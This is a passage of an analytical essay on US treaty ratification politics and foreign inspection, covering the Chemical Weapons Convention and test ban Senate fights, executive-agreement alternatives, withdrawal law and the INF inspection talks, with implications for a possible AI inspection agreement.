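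The convention still failed at the first attempt. Clinton's officials were busy with Bosnia, Haiti and Somalia and did little to promote it. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official who ran a small conservative think tank, sent senators many papers attacking it. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996 and a former supporter of the convention, wrote to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, expressing reservations. Moderate Republicans stopped supporting it, and in September the administration asked Lott to call off the vote shortly before it was due.

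After the election the convention went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, was its leading opponent. Helms demanded concessions before he would release it, most of them unrelated to chemical weapons. He wanted reform of the United Nations, a reorganization of the State Department, a missile defense law and amendments to two other arms treaties.

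This time Clinton had a deadline, because the convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. He promoted it in his State of the Union address and recruited retired commanders to endorse it. Its supporters commissioned a poll, which found that even conservatives favored the ban. According to Bower, some Republicans worried about becoming known as the party of poison gas.

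Clinton also made concessions, agreeing to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, according to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*. In mid-April Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, agreed to take the convention out of Helms's committee and hold a vote on April 24. Senators would vote on a resolution of approval that Helms had written, with 33 conditions. The two sides had already accepted 28 of these. Supporters set out to strike the other five, which they could do by simple majority.

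Two of the five would have made the United States wait for other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, to join. Another required the CIA to be highly confident of detecting violations as small as one ton of chemical agent, and another called for changes to the convention's articles on assistance and trade in chemical technology. The fifth would have barred inspectors from any country that Washington considered a sponsor of terrorism or a violator of American nonproliferation law. The convention already let a host reject particular inspectors, but Leklem thought a blanket ban could have caused diplomatic confrontations. The Senate removed the ban by 56 votes to 44, which would not have been enough if the agreement had required two-thirds to remove a condition.

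Lott withheld his support until the last day. He argued that the articles on assistance and trade would help chemical weapons spread. On April 24 Clinton promised him in a letter to "be prepared to withdraw from the treaty" if other members abused those articles and endangered supreme American interests. Lott called the promise "ironclad" and backed the convention. The Independent reported that the letter had decided his vote, although Lott also cited the advice of military commanders. Some Senate staff members thought his most important contribution was allowing a vote at all.

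The convention passed by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, and Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favor, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. If eight of those 29 Republicans had voted against it, the convention would have failed.

The 28 remaining conditions were almost as long as the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Congress had to authorize every payment to the OPCW, which employs the inspectors, and the Senate capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. If an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused it financial harm, the United States would withhold half its contribution until the organization waived the employee's immunity or the parties resolved the matter. Two other conditions set out the rules on warrants and samples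 that Congress later wrote into the 1998 implementing act. The Senate also insisted on voting on any future amendment to the convention, which partly addresses Rabkin's worry that a treaty could change after the Senate approved it.

Clinton accepted them all, telling senators in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that they covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". The two-thirds rule helps explain why he conceded so much. With 45 Democrats behind him, he needed 22 Republicans. Under a simple majority, he would have needed only six and could have ignored most of Helms's list. The institutional explanation is strongest here, because it accounts for the terms on which the United States accepted inspection.

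### The test ban in 1999

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Helms said his committee would consider it only after voting on amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and on the Kyoto Protocol, neither of which Clinton had submitted. In July 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter asking for hearings. When Helms refused, Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

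The Democrats did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been organizing opponents since the spring. Lott was confident that he had the votes to defeat the treaty and suddenly offered a quick vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The Democrats had demanded a vote so loudly that they could hardly refuse. On October 1 the Senate unanimously agreed to hold 18 hours of debate, allow each party one amendment, and vote on October 12.

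This schedule left Clinton almost no time for the kind of bargaining he had done in 1997. The INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the Senate floor. The test ban received three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee.

Part of the argument was about verification. The CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting very small nuclear tests in the Arctic. Clinton conceded that such tests were hard to detect, but said the treaty would help by adding 321 monitoring stations and the right to request an on-site inspection. His witnesses argued that any test small enough to escape detection would have little military value.

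Senators also disagreed about whether the United States could maintain its own weapons without testing them. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, said confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline, and he objected to a permanent ban. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters," but they supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded the program for maintaining weapons without testing and the Senate adopted Clinton's safeguards. Under one safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw if his advisers could no longer certify an essential weapon.

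*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, presents the opponents' case. Spring warned that an elaborate monitoring system would create an illusion of safety, because officials would treat a lack of evidence as proof that nobody had cheated. He added that if Russia or China were caught cheating, either could veto action in the UN Security Council. He also feared that American allies would build their own nuclear weapons if they lost faith in the American arsenal. Spring did not object to foreign inspectors entering American sites, and neither of the two main issues at the hearings concerned such inspections. The test ban's defeat is therefore weak evidence that senators objected to foreign inspection of the United States.

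By October 5 both leaders knew the treaty would lose, and they began to discuss a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to raise the treaty again during his presidency. Clinton asked for a postponement but would not make that promise. Daschle then offered to wait until 2001 unless there were "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the schedule required the consent of every senator, and a small group including Helms and Kyl refused.

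In a letter on October 12, 62 senators said they would rather delay the vote. Democrats tried to remove the treaty from the Senate's calendar, a step that needed only a simple majority, but Lott did not give Republicans his approval to join them. The attempt failed 55 to 45, so some of the Republicans who preferred a delay must have voted against it, presumably out of loyalty to their leader.

The treaty lost the next day by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". It was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age, according to *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999).

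Lott denied that party politics affected the result and said thoughtful senators had found the treaty unverifiable and fundamentally flawed. Another opponent, quoted by the International Information Programs office, said the treaty would have harmed the country and "that alone is why it was defeated". Clinton blamed "partisan politics of the worst kind".

The best evidence for the opponents is the vote of Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. He had done more than almost anyone to win Republican votes for the chemical convention, so hostility to arms control cannot explain why he opposed the test ban. He had also wanted to delay the vote, which suggests that he did not share Kyl's wish for a humiliating defeat. The evidence against the opponents is that no Democrat voted against the treaty and only four Republicans voted for it. Doubts about seismology should not divide so neatly by party,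 although Republicans did tend to put more faith in nuclear deterrence and less in treaties. Substantive doubts would probably have led many Republicans to vote against the treaty under any procedure, and the rushed schedule and party loyalty probably led others to do so.

The two-thirds rule alone cannot explain the treaty's defeat, because the treaty fell short even of a simple majority. But the rule may have affected how senators behaved before the vote. With a threshold of 51, Clinton would have needed three more senators, and a moderate Republican could have decided the outcome. Under the two-thirds rule, Clinton was 19 votes short, so a moderate who broke with the party would have angered Lott without saving the treaty.

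### Coalitions and Senate time

The Senate approved the chemical convention and rejected the test ban under the same voting rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference. Bower attributes it to presidential leadership. He compared the two fights because both concerned disarmament treaties, set a Democratic president against a Republican Senate, and involved many of the same people. Using published accounts of how each side built its coalition, he found that Clinton won when he led a campaign with moderate Republicans and outside groups, and lost when he started too late. The failed attempt to approve the chemical convention in 1996 supports his view, since the same treaty passed in 1997.

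Bower's comparison has weaknesses, though. The chemical convention had an industry lobbying for it and a fixed deadline, and it banned weapons the United States had already decided to destroy. The test ban had no comparable lobby, and the weapons laboratories supported it nervously. A president has more reason to campaign for a treaty the Senate is likely to approve, so Clinton may have campaigned harder for the convention partly because its prospects were better. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference was due to his leadership.

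Cirincione (2000), in *Assault on Arms Control*, gave less weight to tactics. He was an arms control advocate at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and he saw the test ban's defeat as part of a wider conservative campaign against agreements that restrained American power. He thought military bases and defense contracts in legislators' districts strengthened that campaign. If he is right, the two-thirds rule made it easier for opponents to defeat the treaty but does not explain why they opposed it.

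Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) offers much broader evidence on why some treaties stall even when they have enough support. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been waiting for Senate approval since 1994, although every president from then until the study had listed it as a priority and more than two-thirds of the Senate sometimes backed it. The paper argues that debating a treaty uses time and political influence that presidents and senators would rather spend on domestic laws. A handful of opponents can make a treaty take more of both by threatening a long debate, even if they are too few to win the vote.

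Kelley and Pevehouse compiled a list of 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took an average of two more years to approve a treaty. About a quarter of the 352 never completed the process. They then used survival models, which estimate how long something takes to happen and what speeds it up or slows it down, to analyze the president's decision to submit a treaty separately from the Senate's decision to approve it.

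Presidents took longer to submit treaties when their party held more seats in Congress. If getting enough votes were the main obstacle, they should have moved faster, because they would have been closer to the 67 votes they needed. Kelley and Pevehouse infer that presidents with many allies spend their time on domestic legislation instead. In the Senate, treaties moved about 40 percent more slowly in years without a presidential election, when more domestic legislation can pass. Treaties that needed an implementing law took about 40 percent longer than others. An inspection treaty for AI companies could face the same delay.

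The effect of party strength is smaller than some of the models' predictions suggest. Presidents submitted 16 percent of waiting treaties a year when their party had a majority and 20 percent when it did not, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models predict that raising the president's party from 35 to 50 percent of the seats adds nearly three years to the wait before submission, but that prediction is for a human rights treaty under a Republican president.

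The theory explains neglect better than it explains open fights. It fits the Law of the Sea, and perhaps Clinton's failure to push for the Chemical Weapons Convention before 1997. It fits the test ban less well, because Helms and Kyl insisted on a vote when most senators wanted to put it off.

### The arithmetic for 2027

Democrats will hold a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January 2027, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL, after gaining nine seats in the midterm elections. It will be their largest majority in 16 years, but it leaves them 11 votes short of 67. Even if every Democrat supported a treaty, 11 of the 44 Republicans would have to join them, and each Democrat who defected would have to be replaced by another Republican.

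In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, which allowed Russian inspectors, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. Democrats then held 58 seats, so they would have needed nine Republicans to reach two-thirds if every senator had voted. Republicans in 2027 may be less willing to support such a treaty, because the party has changed a good deal since 2010.

The figure of 11 Republicans applies to a treaty that Democrats want and most Republicans dislike, but only Donald Trump can submit a treaty until January 2029. If he negotiated an AI agreement and all 44 Republicans supported it, he would need 23 Democrats. He might find them more easily than a Democratic president would find 11 Republicans, for the same reason that Reagan did well in 1988. A Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee, so no Republican could hold the treaty there as Helms did, although Democrats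 could demand concessions of their own.

### Refusals before any vote

The United States has also refused agreements that the Senate never considered, such as the 2001 protocol on biological weapons inspections. The two-thirds rule could explain these refusals if presidents turn down treaties because they expect to lose the Senate vote. Clinton's retreat in September 1996 shows that an expected defeat can stop a treaty without a vote. In 1995 Helms and 26 other senators introduced a resolution urging Clinton not to submit the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They were seven short of the 34 votes needed to block it, but Clinton never submitted it.

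Kelley and Pevehouse found some statistical support for this idea. Presidents waited longer to submit treaties when the committee's chair was more conservative, even after the researchers accounted for the president's party. They also seemed to wait longer when the Senate's most conservative member was further to the right, though the evidence for this is weaker. Both results suggest that presidents anticipate opposition. But the study covers only treaties the United States signed, so it excludes the biological weapons protocol.

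Negotiators may take the Senate into account even earlier. Bower notes that American negotiators on the test ban had sought a ten-year escape clause, permission for very small tests and a more limited inspection system. Moderate Republicans would have liked these terms, but other countries pressed the United States to drop them. It is hard to know whether the negotiators sought them to satisfy the Senate, because the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories had their own reasons for wanting them.

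Better evidence would be a memo or vote count from before the refusal, showing that officials wanted an agreement but gave it up because they could not find 67 senators. For the biological weapons protocol, the evidence suggests that the Senate was not the obstacle, because the George W. Bush administration did not want international inspectors and so had no need to count votes. If the Senate had been the obstacle, the administration should have been willing to accept inspectors under an arrangement that did not need a two-thirds vote.

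## Agreements that avoid a Senate treaty vote

American presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. Leynov (2023), in *Unilateral Executive Withdrawal from Congressional-Executive Agreements*, estimates that treaties make up only about six percent of the agreements the country has entered since 1990. A president who wanted to admit foreign inspectors but could not get 67 senators to approve a treaty would have three other routes.

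Both houses of Congress approve a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary majorities, as they would a law. A president makes a sole executive agreement on his own constitutional authority, and it still binds the country under international law. A political commitment, such as a joint statement, is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. The understanding about AI guardrails that Trump described after meeting Xi in November 2026 was at most a political commitment.

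| Route | Who must approve | Does it bind? | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes, though it often needs a further law to take effect at home | Usually alone, if the treaty allows withdrawal |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities of both houses | Yes, and the approving law also counts as domestic law | Probably alone, unless Congress has forbidden it |
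| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes, but with limited force inside the United States | Alone |
| Political commitment | The president | No | Alone, without breaking international law |

Congress can also authorize agreements in advance and let the president negotiate and sign them without a later vote. Oona Hathaway, a professor at Yale Law School, doubts that this is an adequate substitute for a treaty, because Congress has not seen the text. That objection would be especially strong for inspections. A president could perhaps find an old law that encourages international scientific cooperation, but Congress could not plausibly have meant that law to let foreign officials into American companies.

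### Hathaway's case for using both houses

Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, argued that the United States should approve nearly all its important agreements through both houses of Congress and almost stop using the treaty procedure. She counted 2,744 executive agreements of all kinds between 1980 and 2000, against 372 treaties. Even among agreements with several countries, executive agreements outnumbered treaties by 152 to 130. She found no good reason why some subjects were handled by treaty and others by executive agreement. Trade agreements went to both houses and human rights agreements went to the Senate, mostly because of political fights that had ended decades earlier.

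The State Department makes the initial choice using eight factors, including the risks to the nation, the effect on state laws and the degree of formality the parties want. Hathaway thought only two of them, past practice and the preference of Congress, helped much in choosing between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. Both would probably favor a treaty for anything that resembled arms control. Senators who thought a president was trying to evade their treaty power could also vote against the bill for that reason alone.

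She argues on democratic grounds that the treaty procedure leaves out the House of Representatives and gives too much power to a minority of senators. By her calculation, senators representing about eight percent of the population could block a treaty. David Golove, a law professor who had made a similar argument in the 1990s, agreed with her on this point. In their reply, *Reflections on Treaties' End* (2008), he and Martin Lederman called approval by both houses the more democratic method.

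An agreement submitted as a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes instead of the 67 for a treaty, because opponents can filibuster most bills and it takes 60 senators to stop them. Hathaway acknowledged this but said that seven votes still mattered in a polarized Senate. In 2027, a bill with the support of all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans, compared with 11 for a treaty. Congress can agree in advance to bar filibusters, as it has for trade agreements, but senators would have to be willing to do that for AI.

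The committees responsible for a subject generally handle congressional-executive agreements on it, so the bill could also avoid the Foreign Relations Committee, where Helms held up the chemical convention. Hathaway found no evidence that these committees would be friendlier or more hostile. For AI, the change might simply send the bill to a committee that technology companies already know well.

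Hathaway's best argument for handling inspection agreements this way is that one law can both approve an agreement and put it into effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a separate implementing law after the Senate vote. Golove and Lederman replied that Congress could pass the necessary law before the president ratified a treaty, and that the Constitution requires the House's involvement only in a few areas, such as spending money and creating federal crimes. Their reply is fair for many treaties, but an inspection system usually needs money and may need penalties for obstructing inspectors. Even if Congress passed the law first, the president would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate as well as the House's approval.

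Some scholars doubt that arms control agreements can avoid the treaty procedure. Louis Henkin, a leading authority on the law of foreign affairs, thought treaties and agreements approved by both houses of Congress were generally interchangeable, but warned that a major disarmament agreement might seem to call for the "dignity" of a treaty. Yoo argued in 2001 that arms control agreements had to go through the Senate as treaties because they lay outside the powers of Congress. Hathaway replied that Yoo's view of those powers was too narrow to fit much of modern American law. The courts have largely stayed out of the dispute. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it should have been a treaty, an appeals court declined in 2001 to decide the question.

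Yoo's objection would be weaker for AI than for missiles, because Congress's power over interstate commerce probably covers AI companies already.

### How long the commitment would last

A foreign government deciding whether to open its data centers to inspectors would want to know whether the next American president could cancel the deal. Hathaway argued that congressional-executive agreements were more reliable than treaties because courts could enforce them more easily and Congress could write stricter limits on withdrawal into the law.

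Golove and Lederman doubted Hathaway's claim in *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (Opinio Juris, 2008). They accepted that it was occasionally true but saw no reason why the Senate could not write the same protections into a treaty. Hathaway replied in *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008) that her critics were really arguing that the two forms were equally strong. If so, they had given up the usual view that a treaty is the stronger commitment.

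*Rational Treaties* (Yoo 2011) argues that treaties and congressional-executive agreements each have an advantage. Before an agreement is made, a treaty is better evidence that the country intends to keep its promise, because a president needs more political capital to win two-thirds of the Senate. Once made, a congressional-executive agreement is, in Yoo's view, harder to escape, because ending it would mean undoing a statute.

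*Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley 2018) argues that if a president can leave a treaty without Congress, he can leave a congressional-executive agreement without it too. Both usually contain a clause allowing withdrawal, and presidents have long used such clauses without asking Congress. Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan this way, and George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Members of Congress sued both times, but the courts dismissed the cases without deciding who was right. According to an article at Just Security, a legal website, presidents have made about two dozen unilateral withdrawals since the Taiwan case, and Congress formally opposed none of them.

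In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Harold Koh argues for a "mirror principle," under which leaving an agreement should normally require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, the Justice Department claimed in 2020 that the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president, which would mean that Congress could not restrict it. Congress has since passed a law that prohibits the president from leaving NATO without approval from either the Senate or Congress as a whole, but no president has tested it.

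Hathaway and Bradley disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hathaway accepts that a president can withdraw from an agreement alone unless Congress has expressly limited his power to do so. She adds that any part of the approving law that works independently of the agreement stays in force after withdrawal. This would give the other side little assurance about inspections, because a law on warrants for foreign inspectors could remain in force for years while the president stopped inviting any inspectors.

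### The arms control statute and the duty to report

Congress anticipated some of this in 1961, when it created an arms control agency. Under a federal statute, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), the country can bind itself to militarily significant cuts or caps on its forces and weapons only through a treaty or an agreement that Congress authorizes by "further affirmative legislation".

The provision therefore prevents a president from relying on an older law to make a serious arms control agreement, but it expressly allows congressional-executive agreements. It applies only to obligations, so it does not cover promises without legal force. Because it covers action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", a president might also argue that it does not apply when he acts under the Constitution rather than an act of Congress.

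The provision might well cover an agreement that capped the computing power available for military AI, but letting an inspector into a commercial data center does not by itself reduce or limit armaments. The same chapter also counts the inspection of armaments under an international agreement as a form of arms control. It lets the secretary of state plan inspection systems but put them into effect only "as authorized by law". Senators could reasonably argue from that wording that Congress never meant inspections to begin on the president's authority alone.

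A president who avoids a Senate vote still has to tell Congress what he has agreed to. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required presidents to send Congress every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days. The act did not cover nonbinding agreements, which gave presidents a reason to prefer them. Congress narrowed this exemption in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report monthly and include nonbinding arrangements that could significantly affect foreign policy, along with their texts and the legal authority for them.

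The amended law exempts nonbinding arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. A promise to show foreign officials a military AI facility could therefore be left out of the monthly report. Even when the law applies, Congress learns about the deal but gains no new power to stop it.

### Arms control without a treaty, 1972 to 2016

Richard Nixon used the congressional-executive route for the SALT I Interim Agreement, which he signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The agreement froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, to the Senate, but he submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses, which approved it by wide margins that September. This is evidence against Yoo's claim that arms control must go through the treaty procedure.

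The Interim Agreement is weaker evidence that approval by both houses can rescue unpopular agreements, because it had enough support that it could almost certainly have passed as a treaty. Congress also used its vote to ask that any future treaty give the United States forces no smaller than the Soviet Union's, so the president did not avoid conditions. Approval by both houses also did not prevent arguments about what the text meant. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, includes the agreement's definition of a "heavy" missile among four major disputes between presidents and Congress over arms control agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's launchers by satellite, and neither admitted inspectors.

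In September 1991 George H. W. Bush avoided Congress altogether. With the Soviet Union falling apart, he announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove such weapons from its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Neither man signed anything, so the 1961 provision did not apply.

These initiatives quickly took many more nuclear weapons out of service than most treaties have. But they included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it had promised. Speed mattered most in 1991 because American officials worried about who would control Soviet weapons in a few months' time, and negotiating over inspectors would have taken longer than either side thought it had.

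The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for very intrusive inspections. Iran let the IAEA monitor its enrichment plants continuously and accepted a procedure for settling disputes over access to other sites within 24 days. In return, the United States and its partners lifted sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments, so it did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty.

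Congress insisted on a say anyway. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 in May 2015, stopped Obama from lifting sanctions set by law while Congress reviewed the deal. It also allowed Congress to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. Opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 senators in favor. In September, 58 senators voted to advance the resolution, two short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster, so the 42 who voted against were enough to preserve the deal.

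Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that Obama's successor could cancel the nuclear deal with the stroke of a pen, and Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. Iran later cut back the inspectors' access. According to *Rejoining Treaties*, the international commitments that Trump reversed early in his presidency were mainly ones that Obama had made without the treaty procedure. But Trump also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously.

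Obama's last attempt to avoid a Senate vote concerned the nuclear test ban treaty that the Senate had rejected in 1999. In 2016 his administration planned a UN Security Council resolution that would reaffirm national moratoriums on testing and urge countries to bring the treaty into force. On August 12 Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, accused him in a letter of trying to "circumvent the U.S. Congress and the Senate's constitutional role". Corker argued that Bush had in effect withdrawn the American signature from the treaty, and that the resolution would place the country under the restrictions of a treaty it had not ratified.

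Michael Krepon replied in a piece for the Stimson Center that the resolution would not be legally binding and that presidents had often supported treaties at the UN before the Senate approved them. Bush had given formal notice when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but he had never announced that he was canceling Clinton's signature on the test ban. That signature already obliged the United States to respect the test ban's purpose.

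Krepon was right about the Constitution, but he agreed with Corker that the resolution would strengthen the argument that customary international law, which grows out of what countries habitually do, prohibits nuclear tests. He thought this was a good reason to support the resolution. A senator who had opposed the treaty could reasonably see the resolution as a way to get part of the treaty without his vote. The Security Council adopted it in September, with 14 votes in favor and Egypt abstaining.

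The text Corker objected to did not provide for inspectors in the United States or impose any new duty on American companies. A president who tried to use the same method to bring foreign inspectors into AI companies should expect much stronger opposition.

### Who can open the door

A president would also face a legal obstacle that did not arise in any of these precedents. He can promise another government that its inspectors will see an American data center, but the promise gives them no right to enter a privately owned building. As at chemical plants, they need the owner's consent or a law that requires the owner to admit them, normally with a warrant.

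A sole executive agreement would probably not solve the problem. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Belmont* (1937) that such an agreement could override state law, but that case concerned the settlement of claims with the Soviet government after the United States recognized it. Letting foreign officials search a company is very different. The closer precedent may be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, even to keep them running during the Korean War.

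The president has much more freedom at sites the government owns. He commands the armed forces and directs the agencies that run the national laboratories, so he could invite foreign officials to a military base or a government supercomputer. He would still have to follow the laws that protect nuclear secrets, and Congress could refuse to pay for the visits. The federal government has also offered companies land to build data centers on, and a company could consent to inspections by signing a lease that requires it to admit inspectors.

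These powers would cover little of the AI industry, because private companies train the most advanced models, mostly in buildings that they or other companies own. A president could try to persuade these companies to admit inspectors, and a company that wanted government contracts might find it hard to refuse. But a system that depends on consent gives other countries no assurance about companies that refuse, and those are the companies they would most want to inspect.

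### Whether avoiding the rule has brought in more inspectors

If the two-thirds rule were the main reason the United States resists inspection, presidents should have admitted inspectors more readily when they did not need the Senate. They sometimes did admit inspectors without a Senate vote. In the early 1960s the United States let IAEA inspectors into a handful of American reactors, and in 1964 it added a privately owned power plant at Rowe, Massachusetts. The Senate had approved the agency's founding statute in 1957 but did not vote on these inspections. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site, two years before the Senate approved the treaty they were helping to prepare. Under a 1997 executive agreement, Russian monitors visited American reactors that had once made plutonium for weapons.

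Foreign inspectors have entered the United States without a Senate vote, and at Rowe international inspectors could enter a private plant that way because the owner was willing. But these arrangements were small. The reactors in the 1997 agreement had already shut down, and the Nevada visit was an experiment. The inspections that reached furthest into American bases and factories all took place under agreements approved by two-thirds of the Senate: the INF Treaty, START I, the chemical convention and New START.

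Political commitments have supported regular inspections elsewhere. In 1986 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most of Europe agreed in Stockholm to short-notice inspections of military activities, without signing a treaty. The agreement applied only in Europe, for reasons unrelated to the Senate's voting rule, so Soviet inspectors could visit American troops in West Germany but not in the United States.

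The comparison is imperfect because presidents choose the route after they have some idea of what an agreement will contain. They may use treaties for the most demanding inspections because the other side wants a solemn promise or because senators insist on voting. That could hide some of the rule's effect. Still, if the rule were the main obstacle, there should be at least a few cases of a president abandoning a treaty and then bringing in the same inspectors by another route, and there is no clear example.

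The 2001 protocol on biological weapons fits this pattern because the Bush administration never asked both houses of Congress to approve the protocol's inspectors in an ordinary bill.

Even without a treaty vote, Congress would have to act before foreign inspectors could enter an unwilling private AI company. The company would have to admit them only if a law required it, and opponents could filibuster the bill. The president would then need 60 senators instead of 67, as well as the House.

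## The defense establishment: secret sites and negotiating reversals

Long before Congress sees an inspection agreement, officials in Washington decide what American negotiators may offer. The Pentagon, the nuclear weapons laboratories and the intelligence agencies take part in that decision, and they hold many of the secrets a foreign inspector might see. A president gets credit for a treaty that leaves base commanders to work out how to hide secret aircraft from inspectors. According to the bureaucratic explanation, the United States limits inspection because the agencies it burdens have a strong influence on the text during negotiations.

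The explanation also implies that an agency should start objecting to a demand for unlimited inspection when the other side starts to look likely to accept it. While the other side is sure to reject the demand, the agency has little reason to fight it, because no inspectors will arrive. The INF talks fit this pattern well, and the chemical weapons talks fit it on thinner evidence.

### The INF talks, 1987

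*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the Pentagon's inspection agency, reports that the United States had proposed on-site inspection to Moscow for more than 30 years. Even while Moscow was refusing, some American intelligence officials disliked the idea. In a 1985 memo to the CIA's leaders, one official asked why anyone would want a deal so sweeping that it needed on-site inspection with a country that was huge, hostile and secretive.

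In March 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place" and were surprised when Moscow accepted, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). In April Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough inspection system than Washington was prepared for. Later that month Soviet negotiators proposed a draft treaty with on-site inspections, according to FAS's *Nitze on INF Terminology*.

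Reagan's advisers still worried that the inspections would be too weak. On July 8 Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned the White House chief of staff that senators would examine verification closely and that the treaty needed the tightest possible arrangements. He attached a memo from the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who doubted that the two sides could agree on effective inspections. If they trusted each other enough for that, Weinberger wrote, they probably would not need a treaty. Both memos are in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*.

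About seven weeks later Reagan approved a proposal that dropped the demand to keep inspectors permanently at missile plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites. Officials said the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, opposed challenge inspections where inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet inspections near their own sensitive bases.

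The State Department denied that it had softened its verification plan. In July Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate all the missiles under discussion, whereas an earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to police because finding even one missile proves a violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley added that nobody would need to monitor the missile factories because the treaty would require both sides to dismantle them. But in the same report, Weinberger said he did not want the Soviets to use verification to acquire American technology unrelated to the agreement.

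Oakley's first argument was reasonable, but the second did not work for Votkinsk, the plant that assembled the SS-20. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, Carlucci said there was evidence that the same plant was making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty would not ban. A plant making SS-25s would stay open, and the two missiles looked much alike. Washington went back to asking for permanent monitors, and the final treaty put Americans at Votkinsk and Soviet officials at Magna. Carlucci had said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence community, so presumably some of its members lost that argument. They did better on suspect sites, since the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit places outside the agreed lists.

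Two American diplomats who worked on the treaty later described the argument, and neither attributed it only to agencies guarding secrets. Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, recalled in the oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (ADST, 2016) that his team kept thinking of ways to cheat and then of inspections that would detect the cheating. Each stricter rule for the Soviets also applied to the United States. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because under the American proposal Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. Glitman also doubted that Moscow would have carried out its most generous offers, which he thought were partly propaganda.

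The other diplomat was harsher. He wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that substantial parts of the Reagan administration had wanted no agreement and had argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. If he is right, the change in August was more a defeat for officials who had never expected the inspections to happen than a change of mind. But he had spent years arguing with these people, and the White House file suggests that at least some of them cared about verification for its own sake.

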